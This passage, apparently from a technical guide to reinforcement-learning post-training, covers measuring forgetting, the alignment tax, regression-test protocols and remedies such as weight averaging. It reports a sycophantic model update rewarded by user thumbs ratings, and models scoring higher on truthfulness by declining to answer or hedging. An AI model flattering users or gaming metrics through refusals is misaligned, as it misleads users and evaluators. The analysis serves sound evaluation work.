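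The A/B test relied on human judgement of responses to new prompts, which is usually the strongest of the four measurements. But OpenAI's A/B tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage, and the update had added a reward based on the same thumbs ratings. The test was therefore not independent of the reward, even though the evaluators were human. If users tend to reward agreement, a more agreeable model will do well in both training and testing.

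OpenAI said afterwards that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also committed to blocking a launch over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good.

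## Measuring the effect on general tasks

Reinforcement learning can make a model better at chat but worse at translation. The same weights produce its chat responses and its translations, so every update affects both. If the training prompts include no translation tasks, the reward doesn't fall when translation gets worse. Even when the prompts cover a task, the reward model may score the responses incorrectly, as Amazon found with instruction following. Researchers call the loss of earlier abilities "forgetting", and developers check for it by testing the policy on general tasks as well as the target task.

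Some apparent losses are only changes of format. DROP, a reading-comprehension test, compares the words of a response with those of a reference answer. In one example, the passage lists a city's population by age, and the reference answer is "25 to 44". A chatty model might reply, "The age group with the second most people was 25 to 44." That is correct, but only 3 of its 12 words match, so precision is 0.25 and recall is 1. A plain word count then gives an F1 score, the usual measure of overlap, of

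2 × 0.25 × 1 / (0.25 + 1) = 0.4

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which a well-chosen prompt or a little retraining restored a lost ability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes forgetting as the destruction of knowledge, which only retraining can restore, but that seems too strong as a general rule. A developer who sees a score fall should first repeat the test with a few worked examples in the prompt to show the model the expected format.

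### InstructGPT's alignment tax

Ouyang and colleagues found that PPO left InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 on several public tests. They called this an alignment tax, and worried that a high tax would give developers a reason not to align their models. To reduce it, they added a third term to the training objective:

average score − β × KL divergence + γ × average log-probability of pretraining text

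The new term rewards the policy for continuing to predict text from GPT-3's pretraining data. Its coefficient, γ, was 27.8, and training used eight pretraining examples for every rollout. The table shows the 175-billion-parameter models' scores when the prompt includes worked examples.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
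| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| QuAC (questions in a conversation) | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE (whether a passage supports a claim) | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

The pretraining term removed the losses on SQuADv2, QuAC and HellaSwag, but translation stayed about 3 points below GPT-3 and DROP about 2 points below. PPO started from a different SFT model than the one in the table, so these scores can't show exactly how much performance each stage lost.

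The remaining losses were larger without worked examples. The final model scored 59.9 on SQuADv2 and 15.2 on DROP, compared with 64.3 and 27.5 for GPT-3. The SFT model in the table also scored only 15.8 on DROP without examples, but it slightly beat GPT-3 with them, so its loss looks like a problem of format. The loss from plain PPO was more serious because worked examples did not remove it.

Labellers liked the models about equally with and without the pretraining term, but adding it doubled the training time and reduced the gain in truthfulness. On TruthfulQA, the smallest model gave true and informative answers 52.4% of the time after plain PPO and 28.5% with the pretraining term. For the largest model, the figures were 75.2% and 68.9%. Perhaps pretraining text brings back some of the common falsehoods that TruthfulQA tests for.

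Strengthening the KL penalty instead worked poorly. Ouyang and colleagues tried coefficients up to 2.0, which is 100 times the normal value, on the smallest model. Scores on SQuADv2 and DROP never fully recovered, and the reward fell sharply. The penalty compares the two models only on responses to the training prompts, so it does little to preserve behaviour that those prompts never elicit.

### Reinforcement learning compared with SFT

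More recent experiments suggest that reinforcement learning forgets less than SFT does. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use. A method can appear to forget less simply by learning less, so they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the methods at equal accuracy on the new task. As that accuracy rose, the average score on six general benchmarks hardly changed with GRPO but fell with SFT, most steeply after training on mathematics.

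Chen and colleagues found the same pattern with larger models. In each run they trained a model on one task and measured the average change in performance on the others. Their SFT data came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and they kept only correct responses. Where the reported loss is negative, performance on the other tasks improved slightly.

| Model and target task | SFT: gain on target | SFT: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain on target | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
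|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, number puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instruction following | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, number puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

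They also tested chat ability with AlpacaEval. The Llama model's win rate fell from 41.6% to 0.0% after SFT on number puzzles, but was 42.0% after GRPO. The score of zero suggests that the model had stopped responding normally to chat prompts, not that it had lost everything it knew.

Both teams attribute the difference to on-policy data, which means the model learns from its own current responses. Suppose a model gives correct answer A 45% of the time, correct answer B 15% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. Reinforcement learning that rewards both correct answers equally tends to preserve their ratio, so the model ends at 75% A and 25% B. Its KL divergence from the starting model is then log(1/0.6), or 0.51 nats. If every SFT example gives answer B, the model has to diverge by 1.90 nats to be equally accurate.

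The experiments support this explanation. Shenfeld and colleagues found that training only on the model's own correct responses, without penalising wrong ones, preserved abilities about as well as GRPO did. Chen and colleagues found that SFT caused little or no forgetting if they generated new responses from the current model at the start of each epoch. Generating them only once, before training, was not enough. They also found that removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except when they trained Llama models on instruction following.

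SFT can cause forgetting even when all its examples are correct. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows in a simple linear model that fitting the style of the examples can change the model's answers on earlier tasks.

### Whether KL divergence predicts forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues also propose that the further a model moves from its starting point on the new task, the more it forgets. They measure this distance as KL divergence averaged over the starting model's responses, whereas the usual KL penalty averages over the policy's. The divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in language models.

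Later results are mixed. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting, so KL divergence accounts for only about 27% of the variation in forgetting. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found no association under GRPO. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model by SFT and then continued with reinforcement learning. The final model had moved further from the original than the SFT model had, but it kept more of its earlier abilities. It also shared 68% of the attention heads that the original used for the science task, compared with 52% for the SFT model. Although that study covers one model and one task, a developer can't treat a low KL divergence as a substitute for testing general tasks.

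Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, explain why the rule can fail. What matters for an old task is how far the policy has moved on that task's prompts, and the new task's prompts may reveal little about this. If scores range from 0 to 1, they prove that the loss on the old task is at most

√(D / 2)

where D is the KL divergence for whole responses to the old task's prompts. A divergence of 0.02 nats limits the loss to 10 points out of 100. At 2 nats the limit is 100 points, so the bound is useful only for very small changes.

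Luo and colleagues also challenge the idea that reinforcement learning largely avoids forgetting. They trained a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model on five recent tasks in sequence, including navigation, geometry and financial charts. Its average score on 11 general benchmarks fell from 59.5 to 44.9 with SFT, and to between 50.9 and 53.1 with reinforcement learning, depending on the algorithm. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than SFT, but a loss of 6 to 9 points is still serious. The changes also varied widely between benchmarks. With GRPO, the score on a visual mathematics test rose by 8 points, while the score on a test of real-world photographs fell by 21.

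All these comparisons used rewards that check whether an answer is correct, and the results may not carry over to a learned reward. Once the policy's answers are correct, further changes can't increase the reward from a correctness check. A reward model almost always scores some responses higher than others, so training can keep changing the policy. InstructGPT dropped 18 points on SQuADv2 despite on-policy training with a KL penalty, so neither guarantees that performance on general tasks will be preserved.

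### Changes that accuracy tests miss

**Diversity.** *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes how a policy can collapse onto one type of response. Under the KL-penalised objective, the best possible policy gives each response a probability proportional to

π_ref(y|x) × e^(r/β)

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write either of two good stories, and the reward model scores one of them 0.5 higher. With β = 0.05, the best policy writes that story about 22,000 times as often as the other. Real runs stop well before that point, but they also shift toward the higher-scoring story.

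An accuracy score may not show that a model's responses have become less diverse. One model might solve half the problems every time and never solve the rest, while another solves every problem half the time. Both score about 50% with one attempt per problem. With 16 attempts, the first still solves half the problems and the second solves almost all of them. For open-ended prompts, developers can sample several responses to each prompt and count how many are meaningfully different.

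**Calibration.** A model is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 80% are correct. Reinforcement learning can make calibration worse because the reward depends on the answer, not on whether the model's probabilities are accurate. Ouyang and colleagues measured a related property, how evenly models divided their probability between two versions of a sentence, such as one with "he" and one with "she". An even split scores 1 bit. GPT-3 averaged 0.735 bits, equivalent to a split of about 79 to 21. PPO lowered the average to 0.618, and PPO with pretraining text mixed in returned it to 0.737. Plain PPO therefore made the model more certain, but the result doesn't show whether calibration got worse, because neither version of a sentence is the right answer. To test calibration, a developer groups questions by the model's confidence and checks its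 accuracy in each group.

A model can score higher on truthfulness by declining to answer more often. Ouyang and colleagues tested models on a version of TruthfulQA whose prompt told them to reply "I have no comment" unless they were certain, and that reply counted as true. The 6-billion-parameter PPO model gave true answers 92.8% of the time, compared with 41.4% for GPT-3 of the same size. When only answers that were both true and informative counted, PPO scored 18.7% and GPT-3 21.2%. Developers should therefore report how often the model declines to answer, and test it on harmless requests that it ought to fulfil.

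Hedging is harder to count. For example, InstructGPT's answer to a question about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin was that there was no way to predict accurately what would happen. Ouyang and colleagues suspect the hedging came partly from telling labellers to reward humility.

Longer responses take more compute to generate and can lower accuracy if they hit the token limit. If an extra 5% of responses run out of tokens before the final answer, accuracy can fall by up to 5 percentage points even though the reasoning is as good as before. Repeating the test with a higher limit shows whether the token limit caused the drop.

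### A protocol for regression tests

1. Before training, choose the general tasks and write down the largest acceptable loss on each. Choosing afterwards makes it easy to leave out the tests that went badly.
2. Test the starting checkpoint with the same prompts, chat template, temperature, token limit and scoring code that later checkpoints will get. Test it at least twice to see how much the scores vary.
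3. Test the chosen checkpoint from each training run.
4. Record refusals, response length, unfinished responses and diversity along with accuracy.
5. Compare the models question by question, and accept a checkpoint only if the data rule out a loss larger than the limit.
6. Repeat any test that shows a worrying loss, and read some of the responses that changed, before altering the training.

The second step matters because scores from different evaluation runs may not be comparable. Rufus-Air scored 90.0 on AIME 2025 and 80.7 on IFBench in one evaluation, but 88.3 and 76.9 in another, although Chang and colleagues had not changed the model. Comparing the 76.9 with the IFBench score of 80.0 from before the final stage would suggest a loss of about 3 points, but scores from the same evaluation show a small gain.

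AIME is a particularly noisy test because each of its 30 problems is worth 3.3 points. If a model has an 85% chance of solving each problem, its scores on two runs with one attempt per problem can easily differ by as much as 18 points. Averaging 32 attempts per problem reduces this difference to about 3 points, but the result still reflects only 30 problems.

Comparing models question by question makes better use of a larger test. Suppose that on 1,000 questions the trained model gets 60 wrong that the starting model got right, and gets 40 right that the starting model got wrong. The net loss is 2 points, with a 95% margin of

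1.96 × √(60 + 40) / 1,000 = 0.0196

or about 2 points. The true loss could be anywhere from almost nothing to 4 points. If the developer had set a limit of 3 points, this checkpoint would not pass, although the measured loss is below the limit. A test that finds no significant loss may simply be too small to detect one. If 10% of answers change and the true loss is zero, it takes about 3,800 questions to get the margin down to 1 point.

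Running many tests also makes false alarms more likely. If a developer runs 20 independent tests on a model that has not changed, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant loss.

Developers should run the full set of tests after each stage of a pipeline. Chang and colleagues compared each stage with the checkpoint it started from, but their progress table mostly covers the benchmarks each stage targeted. Rufus-Air's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, was 67.8 after the coding-agent stage and 65.6 at the end. Two stages came between these measurements, so the table can't show which one lowered the score. The difference is 11 of 500 problems and may just be noise.

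### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Effect on general tasks | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing in pretraining text | Removed most of InstructGPT's losses | Twice the training time and a smaller gain in truthfulness |
| Stronger KL penalty | Did not fully restore InstructGPT's scores | Much lower reward |
| Averaging weights | Best trade-off among the methods in a 2023 comparison | Some of the gain on the target task |
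| Filtering prompts | Amazon adopted it after other abilities declined, but gives no scores | Fewer prompts |
| Reordering stages | Later stages can repair a loss | Later stages can also undo the gain on the target task |
| Protecting important weights | Prevented most forgetting in one set of experiments | Slightly lower accuracy on new tasks |

**Averaging weights** combines the model from before reinforcement learning with the one from after it:

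weights = (1 − α) × before + α × after

With α = 1 the developer keeps the trained policy unchanged, and lower values bring back more of the starting model. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) found a pronounced alignment tax in a 3-billion-parameter model, and this simple average balanced the target task and earlier abilities better than many other methods. Using different values of α for different layers improved the balance further. The developer can try several values without more training and choose the highest one that keeps every general task within its limit.

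Mixing old data into fine-tuning also has some theoretical support. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a simple model with one old behaviour and one new one. SFT on new data alone eventually removes the old behaviour entirely, even though the model could represent both, and replaying some old data prevents this. In the same analysis, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty hardly disturbs the old behaviour, because its target explicitly includes that behaviour. But the KL penalty was not enough for InstructGPT, and the amount of pretraining text mattered. When Ouyang and colleagues used four pretraining examples per rollout instead of eight, the policy often kept getting worse at predicting pretraining text.

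**A stronger KL penalty** did not consistently help across model sizes in experiments by Luo and colleagues. Adding one to GRPO raised the 4-billion-parameter model's final average on the five training tasks from 48.5 to 52.2, but the models learned new tasks less well.

**Reordering** the training stages involves a trade-off. Amazon put RLHF last, so no later stage could repair the damage. NVIDIA put it earlier in Nemotron-Cascade, and later training repaired the loss in instruction following. But later training can also weaken what RLHF achieved. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) trained models for safety with GRPO and then fine-tuned them on school mathematics. The models' safety and helpfulness scores both fell as they moved further from the starting checkpoint, though larger models lost less.

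After each task, Luo and colleagues **protect the weights** that changed most by penalising further changes to them. The 4-billion-parameter model's average on general benchmarks rose from 59.5 to 64.3, although its score on real-world photographs fell from 68.2 to 49.4. Its accuracy on each new task just after training was only 0.3 points lower than with the same algorithm without protection. Protecting randomly chosen weights hardly helped. The method protects nothing during the first task, because it needs an earlier round of training to identify the important weights.

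If a finished policy has lost too much general ability, weight averaging is the obvious remedy to try first, since it needs only the two checkpoints and some evaluations. If no average passes the tests, the next training run could mix in pretraining text or examples of the abilities that declined.
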